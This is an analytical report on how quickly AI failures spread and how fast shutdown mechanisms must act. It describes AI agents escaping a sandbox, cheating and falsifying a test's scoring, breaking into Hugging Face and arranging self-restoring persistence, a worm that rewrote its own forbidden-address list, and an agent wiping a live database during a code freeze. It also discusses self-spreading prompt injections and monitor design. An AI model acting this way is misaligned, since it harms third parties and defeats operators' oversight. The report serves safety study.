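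Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology legislation, lists the bill as under deliberation and its introduction as the only event.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That consultation would probably take hours or longer. Such an order could end a failure that lasts for days, or force a company to act if it refuses to, but it would come too late for a failure like Knight's. For fast failures, the useful part of the bill is the requirement that companies maintain a shutdown capability, and its value depends on how quickly they can use it.

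Available times differ so widely that a single time limit for all AI systems would be hard to justify. Regulators could instead require each operator to name the harms its stop is meant to prevent, estimate the available time for each, and show by testing that the whole stop takes less time than that. Chemical plants already compare the response time of their shutdown systems with the process safety time in a similar way. An AI operator's test would have to run from the start of a planted fault until the last queued job is cancelled. Operators should also disable the automatic stop in some drills to measure how long people take without it.

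## How fast failures spread

Whether a stop is fast enough depends on how the harm grows once the failure begins. A single system can repeat an error at machine speed, or systems can pass a fault to one another. A company can also release a fault everywhere at once, and an overload can spread through a service that many systems share.

| How the harm grows | What sets the pace | Harm curve |
|---|---|---|
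| One system repeats an error | How fast that system acts | Linear |
| Systems pass on a fault | How often each passes it on, and for how long | Exponential, then flat as targets run out |
| A fault goes everywhere at once | How soon systems take up the release | A jump, sometimes followed by a steep straight line |
| An overload passes through a shared service | How much spare capacity is left | Almost nothing up to a limit, then a collapse |

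The losses at the online shop, the financial firm with the looping agent and Knight Capital came from repeated errors, and losses of this kind grow roughly linearly. Running 1,000 copies of a faulty agent makes them grow 1,000 times faster, but still at a steady rate. All the harm still comes from systems the operator already runs, so disconnecting them stops it.

A fault can also pass down a chain of systems and then stop. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution, some of which used the output of others. When one agent failed its checks, the simulated control system blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. No output in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so a map of the dependencies shows in advance how far a fault can reach. The map is reliable only if it contains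 no hidden loops, a difficulty the paper acknowledges. If agents can keep passing a fault to new agents, the operator has to consider whether the spread will end by itself.

### The contagion threshold

Suppose an AI agent picks up a bad instruction and copies it into files that other agents read. Each agent that adopts the instruction does the same until somebody isolates it. The average number of new cases that each case produces, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, is then:

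new cases per case = passing rate × time before isolation

If a faulty agent infects another every 10 minutes on average and the operator isolates each one after 8 minutes, each faulty agent infects an average of 0.8 others. One initial case leads to 0.8 further cases, then 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first, before the outbreak dies out. If isolation takes 12 minutes, each faulty agent infects an average of 1.2 others. Each round of infections is then a fifth larger than the last, and the outbreak grows until it runs out of agents to infect.

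The threshold in this example is 10 minutes, but an operator would be unwise to aim for just under it. Isolation after 9 minutes allows a total of 10 cases for each initial one, and isolation after 9.9 minutes allows 100. Isolation after the threshold still slows the spread. With isolation after 12 minutes, the number of cases doubles about every 22 minutes, compared with every 7 minutes without isolation.

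These results are averages, and chance matters most when there are few cases. If infections occur at random and each agent produces 1.2 new cases on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent still has about a 69% chance of dying out, compared with about 2% for an outbreak that starts with ten. An operator who has seen two or three small outbreaks fade could therefore wrongly conclude that the stop is fast enough.

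The calculation also assumes that the operator finds every case. Suppose monitoring misses 10% of the faulty agents, and each missed agent stays active for a day. A missed agent infects 144 others, so the average is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 144 ≈ 15

For a fault that spreads, finding nearly every case can matter more than isolating the typical one quickly. If the operator isolated the other 90% instantly, the average would fall only from 15.1 to 14.4. With isolation still taking 8 minutes, the operator could bring the average below one by missing fewer than about one case in 700, or by adding a second check that found the missed agents within 28 minutes.

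An operator who doesn't know the passing rate can estimate it from the growth in cases. If each new case starts spreading the fault immediately, the longest tolerable time before isolation is about 1.44 times the doubling time. If cases double every hour, the operator has less than an hour and a half to isolate each one.

### Slammer, January 2003

The fastest documented outbreaks come from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

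*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Starting from one machine, that rate gives about 130 infections after one minute and 18,000 after two. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled many of the network connections it used. It still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in total.

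Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes.

By the 1.44 rule, containing Slammer by isolation would have required cutting off each infected machine within about 12 seconds. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response on a Saturday. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking started long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. They concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

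### Reaction time and coverage in "Internet Quarantine"

In *Internet Quarantine*, published the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how quickly and widely a defence would have to act to contain a worm. They simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, each of which probed ten random addresses a second once infected. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks. They did not design for the average outbreak because outbreaks varied so much. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks.

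The simulations compared two kinds of stop. Blacklisting isolates machines one at a time, so the defence has to detect each newly infected machine. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches the worm's code, so detecting the worm once is enough to block it everywhere.

| | Blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|
| What the defence must identify | Each infected machine | The worm, once |
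| When the clock starts | Anew at each infection | At the first infection |
| Longest effective reaction time | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the contagion threshold. In the simulation, an infected machine sending ten probes a second took about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable target, so isolation within that time kept the number of new infections per infected machine below one. The real Code Red spread more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes, which suggests a limit nearer 53 minutes.

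Filtering has something more like an ordinary deadline, because the worm spreads unchecked until the filter starts and stops spreading once it does. To keep infections to 10%, a filter would have to start within 18 minutes against a worm that sends 100 probes a second, and within 2 minutes against one that sends 1,000.

These limits assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. With more realistic coverage, a faster response could not make up for the gaps. When filters at the edge of three quarters of customer networks started after two hours, the simulated Code Red still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through those providers.

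Filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks but could not contain a worm that sent 100 probes a second. The worm still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, even when the filters started in under a second. This is partly because, by the contagion formula, each infected machine would still infect about two others a day through the 0.3% of paths left open, and its owner was unlikely to repair it before then. During the real Code Red outbreak, most owners took sixteen days to remove the flaw.

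An AI operator faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a company filters email between its agents but not shared folders or chat messages, a faster email filter won't stop a fault that can spread through the folders or chat.

### Experiments on instructions that spread between AI agents

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. A sentence hidden in a document can therefore act as a command. If the command makes the model copy it into whatever the model writes next, the command can spread much like a computer worm.

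In 2024 the security researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm named after an internet worm of 1988. It spread between email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests a harder route, in which the assistants never contact each other. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and people exchange only ordinary files, such as reports. To spread, an instruction has to remain in one assistant's memory, reappear in a file that the assistant writes for an unrelated task, and cause the next assistant that reads the file to store the instruction.

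The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three of which received a file containing the instruction. The instruction eventually reached 60–80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running the two most susceptible models. Assistants infected early passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. These averages are rough because each comes from only 19 to 30 early cases. At those rates, a defence would have had to prevent between a quarter and a half of these transmissions to end the early growth.

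The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because people exchanged files at a limited pace. The simulation measures time in scheduled steps, which can't be converted into minutes. In a real office, the pace would depend on how often people share documents, and a stop that took several hours might be fast enough.

Files were the harder problem because they remained infectious after the assistants that wrote them had finished. In one run, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps. Including the infections that followed from those, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30. In another run, one line of infection paused for 23 steps and resumed because someone opened an old file. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, since the next infected file can reinfect the assistant. The time before isolation in the contagion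 formula must therefore run until the operator has removed both the infected files and the agent's access.

In the same runs, just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were the assistants whose files the most people read. Checking widely read files first could therefore prevent much of the spread with relatively little screening, although transmission was more even among the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants.

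A filter that searches for exact text would work less well than it did in the worm simulations. In the smaller simulations, infected assistants repeated the instruction in 68% of the new files they wrote but copied it word for word in only 55%, so the filter could miss about a fifth of the copies. A classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user did better, flagging every infected memory produced by the main version of the attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

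The attack spread with help from an outside service run by the attacker, which received the assistants' files and restored the full instruction before the next person read it. Blocking unknown outside services would leave the assistants to copy the text themselves, with more errors. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to develop an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant.

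#### How much a warning helps

A short warning can reduce the passing rate, and the operator can add it before any outbreak. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents persuade each other to adopt. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one started with an idea to spread. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. In one test, three models adopted an ideology of AI supremacy and three others, including GPT-5.4, did not.

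A second experiment passed an instruction along a chain of agents that lost their working context between sessions but kept certain files. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a report in the Russian computer security press, 55% of attempts through the main file infected the next agent. At that rate, if each infected agent passed the file to two others on average, it would infect an average of 1.1 agents, enough for the instruction to spread.

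Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions of the ideas against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place. According to Xakep, none infected more than one agent in the chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". That conclusion seems fair for agents with the warning, but an attacker with a larger budget might still find a version that gets past it.

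#### Agents that continue unsafe work

Unsafe behaviour may also spread without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents 20 kinds of task. On normal versions, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases, depending on the model. When they took over work that already included unsafe steps and were told to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly requested the same harmful result.

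Testing agents one at a time may therefore greatly underestimate how a group will behave, because an agent that rarely starts an unsafe action may readily continue one. If each agent handed its work to three others in the same state, these rates would produce between 1.2 and 2.9 new cases for each existing one. But the experiments tested only a single handover, using unsafe work the researchers had generated with a modified model, and Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a chain reaction.

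#### A model of continuous cleaning

*AgentWorm* (2026) models a population in which operators regularly clean infected agents, but cleaned agents can catch the fault again. With each agent in contact with five others per cycle and operators cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle, the model's ratio of spread to recovery is 21 to 32, far above the threshold of one. If operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the ratio is still 1.6 to 2.4. To bring it below one, they would have to clean between about two thirds and four fifths of infected agents every cycle.

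These figures come from a model where neither the agents nor their operators learn from earlier infections. A warning like the kind tested in *Mind Viruses* would reduce the rate at which agents pass on infections, so operators would have fewer agents to clean.

### AI agents that break into other machines

An AI agent can also spread by breaking into computers and installing copies of itself, as an ordinary worm does. Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge built such a program and released it in an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). If growth were steadily exponential, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 38 hours, though the program may have spread faster at first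 and then slowed as it ran short of targets.

Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI agents, reported a much higher theoretical speed. In its tests, leading models' success rate at copying themselves onto a new machine rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Its simulator projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That equals a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the projection an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets. The test machines were also weakly defended, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

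| Outbreak | Kind of evidence | Doubling time | Isolate each case within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Real event | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, 2001 | Real event | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Palisade's simulator | Worst-case projection | 53 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Toronto and Cambridge worm | Laboratory test | 38 hours | 55 hours |

The last column applies the 1.44 rule and is only a rough guide for the AI systems, since a new copy needs time to install itself before it can spread. Judging by speed alone, the AI worms would leave far more time to respond than Slammer did, but they may be harder to detect. Slammer sent the same packet every time, so a simple filter could recognise it, while the worm from Toronto and Cambridge worked out a different attack for each machine. It also found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote the list. An operator would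 probably have to isolate machines one by one, and the worm could keep spreading if the operator missed a few.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Real events so far provide much less evidence of spread than the experiments do. In 2026 the security researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy the text into new documents. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and that two attempted repairs failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with the flaw still unfixed. He demonstrated the attack in a product on sale, but his demonstration isn't evidence that the attack has spread among users.

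According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying instructions emerged while it was training its models to resist attacks. The instructions copied themselves into emails, files and workplace chat messages, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools used in training.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved real systems, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had shared information on an unauthorised message board. However, the number of agents that joined the attack doesn't give the rate at which it spread from one agent to another. Wu and colleagues note that some agents may have found the board independently or through information they all received at the start.

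### A fault released everywhere at once

A faulty update can reach many machines directly, without spreading from one to another. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent one to software that its customers run on Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected.

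Withdrawing the update contained the failure within 78 minutes by keeping machines that had not yet received it from crashing. Recovery took much longer because many of the machines that had already crashed did so again whenever they restarted. They could not reliably download a correction, and staff had to restore many of them by hand.

Affected computers did not pass the fault to one another, so isolating individual machines would not have protected any others, and the only useful stop was at the source. If machines had picked up the update at a steady rate, about 109,000 would have received it each minute, and withdrawing it after 10 minutes would have spared over 7 million. The real number would probably have been smaller, since machines already online may have fetched the update almost immediately.

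Detection is easier here because the company knows when it released the update and can watch for trouble from that moment. A fault that affects every machine also produces a stronger signal than one that affects 0.8% of requests. But even an instant alarm would come after the first machines had crashed, which is one reason to release updates in stages, as discussed in a later section.

How easily a company can fix a faulty AI service depends largely on where the faulty software runs. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, the model ran on the company's own servers, so restoring the old version corrected the behaviour for everyone. Until then, the harm had grown at a fast, steady rate with each conversation, and restoring the old version couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. An agent installed on customers' computers is more like CrowdStrike's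 software. If a faulty update disables the part of the agent that receives corrections, the company can stop sending the update but can't repair the copies remotely.

### Overload through shared services

Extra load can cause almost no harm until a service runs out of capacity. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. If one fails, the other nine take about 94 each and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each, more than they can handle. When one of those crashes, the load on the others rises further, and the whole service may go down within moments.

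With this kind of failure, a trigger that counts failed requests would not trip after the first server failed, because no requests would be failing yet. A trigger that measures spare capacity could give a useful warning before any harm occurred, because spare capacity would already have fallen from 15% to under 6%.

Slammer caused most of its damage through overload. Its traffic saturated connections and put database servers out of operation, with effects including cancelled flights and cash machines that stopped working. It carried no instructions to delete or steal anything. Moore and colleagues point out that filtering came too late to limit the infection but did control the excess traffic.

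An overload can also continue after its cause has gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900, and a brief fault leaves 5,000 requests waiting. Each new request now waits five seconds. If callers give up after three seconds and send the request again, the service spends its time answering requests that nobody is waiting for, while the repeats make the queue longer. Repairing the original fault doesn't end the overload, because the repeated requests keep it going.

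AI agents that retry failed calls could easily create this kind of load. The accounting agent described earlier made about four calls a second, which would have little effect on a large service. A thousand agents with the same fault would make over 4,000 calls a second. Fowler's software breaker suits this failure well because it pauses calls after repeated timeouts, giving the queue time to empty.

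## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion measured against the condition

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented AI incident, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published timelines and outside researchers read the agents' records. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into software through a known weakness. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and kept the agents in an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that a shared internal server, which supplied them with software packages, also let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

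The agents then entered the computers that run Hugging Face's live service, using access keys that its users had left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's own systems. They were looking for the test's answers or clues about how OpenAI scored it. They took administrative control of several clusters, which are groups of computers managed as one system, and copied private source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to such tests.

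### From the first signs to the last shutdown

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and all are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden access. |
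| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over the server. |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the server and it fails. Staff discover the intrusion and replace the server. |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read internal files at Hugging Face. |
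| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, early | Agents have administrative access across several clusters, under 13 hours after the first command. |
| 13 July, by 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security monitor at OpenAI raises an alert. |
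| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the evaluation completely. |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more copy. |

On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice to let the evaluation continue. The agents kept their administrator rights for about eight more days, until the server failed and the people repairing it found an administrator account that no staff member had created.

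Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known routes. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, though responders had found it eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed two days after the clean-up began.

The clean-up worked for only a few hours of testing. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the earliest runs in their data began around 21:00 on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

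### OpenAI's stop time

OpenAI had two chances to stop its agents, and lost most of the time at a different stage in each.

| | June episode | July episode |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July |
| Detection latency | Under 28 hours | 11½ days |
| Decision latency | About 8 days | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Actuation latency | A few hours | Up to 30 hours for the evaluation, about 10 days for the last copy of the model |

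In June the monitor worked, but nobody ordered a stop. If the onset was instead 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, detection was almost immediate, since a team noticed the activity at about that time, but the order to stop took nearly six more weeks.

OpenAI's alarm came too late to prevent the July intrusion. Agents first read Hugging Face's files about 77 hours after regaining internet access, so OpenAI had a little over three days to stop them. The alarm came eight days after that first read and nearly six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

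OpenAI completely blocked the evaluation within 36 hours of the alert. If the same response had started within 40 hours of onset, it would have finished before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack, which came from new runs using new routes. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved while the message board and internet access were available, so the model may have learned to look for them. To prevent the attack, the stop would have had to last until staff understood what the agents had been doing and closed every route. Staff had two weeks to do this. The decision to resume on 7 July was therefore at least as important as the advice on 27 June. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

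Agents also did damage inside OpenAI in the five and a half hours after the July alert. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, took control of the machine running the package server, and created another administrator account. According to the report, they read the secrets at 14:43, so pausing first and investigating afterwards could have prevented that if the pause had come within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert.

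OpenAI did not stop the last copy until 29 July because it had not known the copy was running. The copy was a little-used saved version of the same model family. A stop order can only reach copies that appear in the operator's records, so incomplete records add to actuation latency. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the whole company by model, agent or task.

OpenAI discovered its own role partly by chance. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack.

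### Hugging Face's stop time

The agents' last recorded action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after they read their first file, so Hugging Face took at most that long to stop them. The company has not published when its alarm went off or when it ordered access cut, so outsiders cannot divide that total into detection, decision and actuation.

The total is still enough to apply the strict condition to each harm separately. The table's time for the first administrator credential comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's longer technical report.

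| Harm to prevent | When it occurred | Available time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share Hugging Face's credentials on their message board | 11 July, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| An agent runs a command on a server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11½ hours |
| Agents obtain an administrator credential for several clusters | 11 July, 22:43 | 18 hours |
| Agents download private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 44 hours |

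The stop came too late to prevent any of the four harms. A stop within ten hours would have prevented the last three, provided that Hugging Face had also replaced the credentials the agents already held. Only preventing the first would have required an automatic or nearly automatic response.

Software raised the alarm. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real problems from routine noise in the company's security warnings. Connecting several of those warnings revealed the intrusion.

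Accounts differ slightly on what went wrong next. noze writes that several systems produced warnings during the attack but nothing combined them into a single picture. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis published by a security firm, says the software did combine them but didn't page the on-call team, which delayed the response. Both agree that the system failed to raise the severity of the alert. If Hatagale is right, part of the 57 hours was decision latency, because the company had an alarm that nobody was acting on.

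The weekend may have made this worse. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. The company says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious warning pages somebody within minutes on "any day of the week". That wording suggests that weekend cover had been weak, but Hugging Face doesn't say so directly. A missing page would also cause a delay on a weekday, though staff at work would be more likely to notice the warning anyway. The evidence therefore supports a paging delay but doesn't show how much of it was due to the weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

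Faster paging will help Hugging Face only if its system correctly rates the next intrusion as serious. The company could test this by running the July warnings and ordinary weekend activity through the new system and checking which events trigger a page.

Hugging Face also fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to enter, replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. These changes could prevent a similar intrusion or give staff more time to respond to one.

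Cutting off network access was a better stop than removing the agents' programs one at a time. Hatagale reports that the agents had set up eleven machines to restore their programs if deleted, and could switch between many communication channels. To recover, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a training course on testing AI systems.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face does not say whether the refusals delayed the cut-off, but it advises companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

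### How quickly the agents coordinated

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, or roughly ten a minute. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message. Some agents began to assign work to others, and one especially active agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running.

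The group could also change direction within hours. Before the first successful read of Hugging Face's files, about a fifth of the active agents were involved in the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, over 90% had taken part, and most messages on the board were about the attack. An operator who sampled a few agents the day before could easily have underestimated how many would soon join.

These figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made some errors that the investigators didn't catch for a while. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators reconstructed the timing. Small errors in that timing would not change the conclusion that coordination developed within hours.

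Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day and a half before Hugging Face cut access. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but think something outside them probably ended their runs. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions by the attackers on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

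Halting most of the agents, including the group's coordinators, did not contain the failure, because the remaining agents downloaded private source code almost a day later. The intrusion might have gone further if the halted agents had kept running.

### Machine speed and slow harm

Individual steps in the attack were very fast. Hatagale notes that the agents gained administrative access to two clusters within one second of each other. But the whole attack took days, because most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions did not advance it. Only 56, or about 0.3%, moved data out.

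Much of the time went on searching for a way in, and each stage was shorter than the one before.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From internet access to working Hugging Face credentials | 58 hours |
| From credentials to the first internal file | 19 hours |
| From the first file to the first command on a server | 11½ hours |
| From the first command to an administrator credential for several clusters | 6½ hours |

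The agents got their first working key to Hugging Face more than halfway through the time it took them to get that administrator credential. The best time to stop them was before they had that first key, although by then they had already broken into systems outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took control of a testing application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used leaked credentials to store files in someone's account at another company.

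The intrusion supports only the narrow conclusion that a faster off switch would have made little difference to either company without an earlier order to use it. The agents acted at machine speed, but the harm took days, and people could have prevented most of it if they had acted on the signs they had. OpenAI acted too late because it missed signs in May and July, decided in June not to stop, and resumed testing before it understood what had happened. Hugging Face lost time because an alert did not reach the right people.

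Staff may have less time to stop the next attack. Agents that started with working credentials would skip the first 58 hours. If they could already run commands on a server, and the last stage took as long as it did in July, staff would have six and a half hours to stop them from gaining administrative access. That is enough time if someone is paged promptly, but not if nobody sees the alert until Monday.

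### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have been in time?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' chains of thought to far more of its training and testing.

If the claim is right, the alarm would have paged staff by 04:38 on 10 July at the latest. If they could not dismiss it within 30 minutes, OpenAI's new rule would have required them to pause the activity, with more than 23 hours left. Even a delay as long as the one on 20 September, when the automatic stop failed, would have left plenty of time.

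A monitor could probably have recognised the activity. The agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that many tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the test's scorer, and about 7% succeeded in small trials, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran another of its safeguards, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, on some of the July records. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

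But the claim is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. OpenAI's report does not state how the company reached the figure or how often the same monitor would have raised false alarms. With so many agents running, even a low rate matters. If the monitor wrongly flagged one healthy run in 1,000, then 20,000 healthy runs would produce 20 false alarms, and staff might learn to dismiss them. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

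In September the monitor caught one agent within about 15 minutes but had missed or underrated similar cases.

A page also has to lead to a stop. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is developing a system that would end an evaluation if the person paged doesn't respond within a short time, but this would not have changed the outcome in June, because staff did respond. The 30-minute rule is more relevant, as long as an alert counts as a "false positive" only when the agents did nothing wrong, and not whenever somebody finds a familiar explanation for what they did.

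Outside researchers could test the detection part of the claim by feeding the July records, in their original order, to the monitor exactly as it is now and noting when it first pages somebody. They would have to mix in many ordinary runs to measure false alarms. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues used wouldn't be enough by themselves, because OpenAI had selected them for signs of involvement. Hatagale proposes a similar exercise for other defenders, who could replay Hugging Face's record of the attack and count how many actions pass before their own alarm sounds.

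A replay of the July attack would still favour a monitor that OpenAI had improved by studying it. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen, including quieter ones with only a few agents. OpenAI could test the human response by planting a fault in a live evaluation, preferably at a weekend, without warning the on-call staff.

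## Which AI failures outrun any plausible trigger

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took days to do most of their harm, so people at both companies had time to stop them. Other failures happen too fast for that. A failure may also go unstopped simply because nobody installed a stop, so to identify the ones that are too fast, it helps to know the best stop an operator could realistically run.

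### What makes a trigger plausible

A trigger that halted every agent every second would never be late, but nobody would use it. A plausible trigger has to meet three conditions:

1. It watches effects, such as payments, deleted files, outgoing messages and published text.
2. It causes few enough false stops that the operator leaves it switched on.
3. It takes at least the smallest possible detection delay at that rate of false stops, plus the time an order needs to reach the system.

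The third condition gives a lower limit for the stop time:

minimum stop time = smallest detection delay + fastest actuation

Decision latency is zero here because the trigger issues the stop command automatically. A failure outruns every plausible trigger if the harm to be prevented is complete before the minimum stop time has passed.

A failure that outruns this ideal trigger also outruns every real trigger that monitors effects. But an operator can still respond too late to a failure that an ideal trigger would catch, as OpenAI did on 20 September 2026, when its automatic stop did nothing.

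A trigger that detects effects can fire only after at least one effect has occurred. Its usefulness depends on how much of the harm is still to come by then.

### A single irreversible act

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts, reported that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change the live system, but the freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands.

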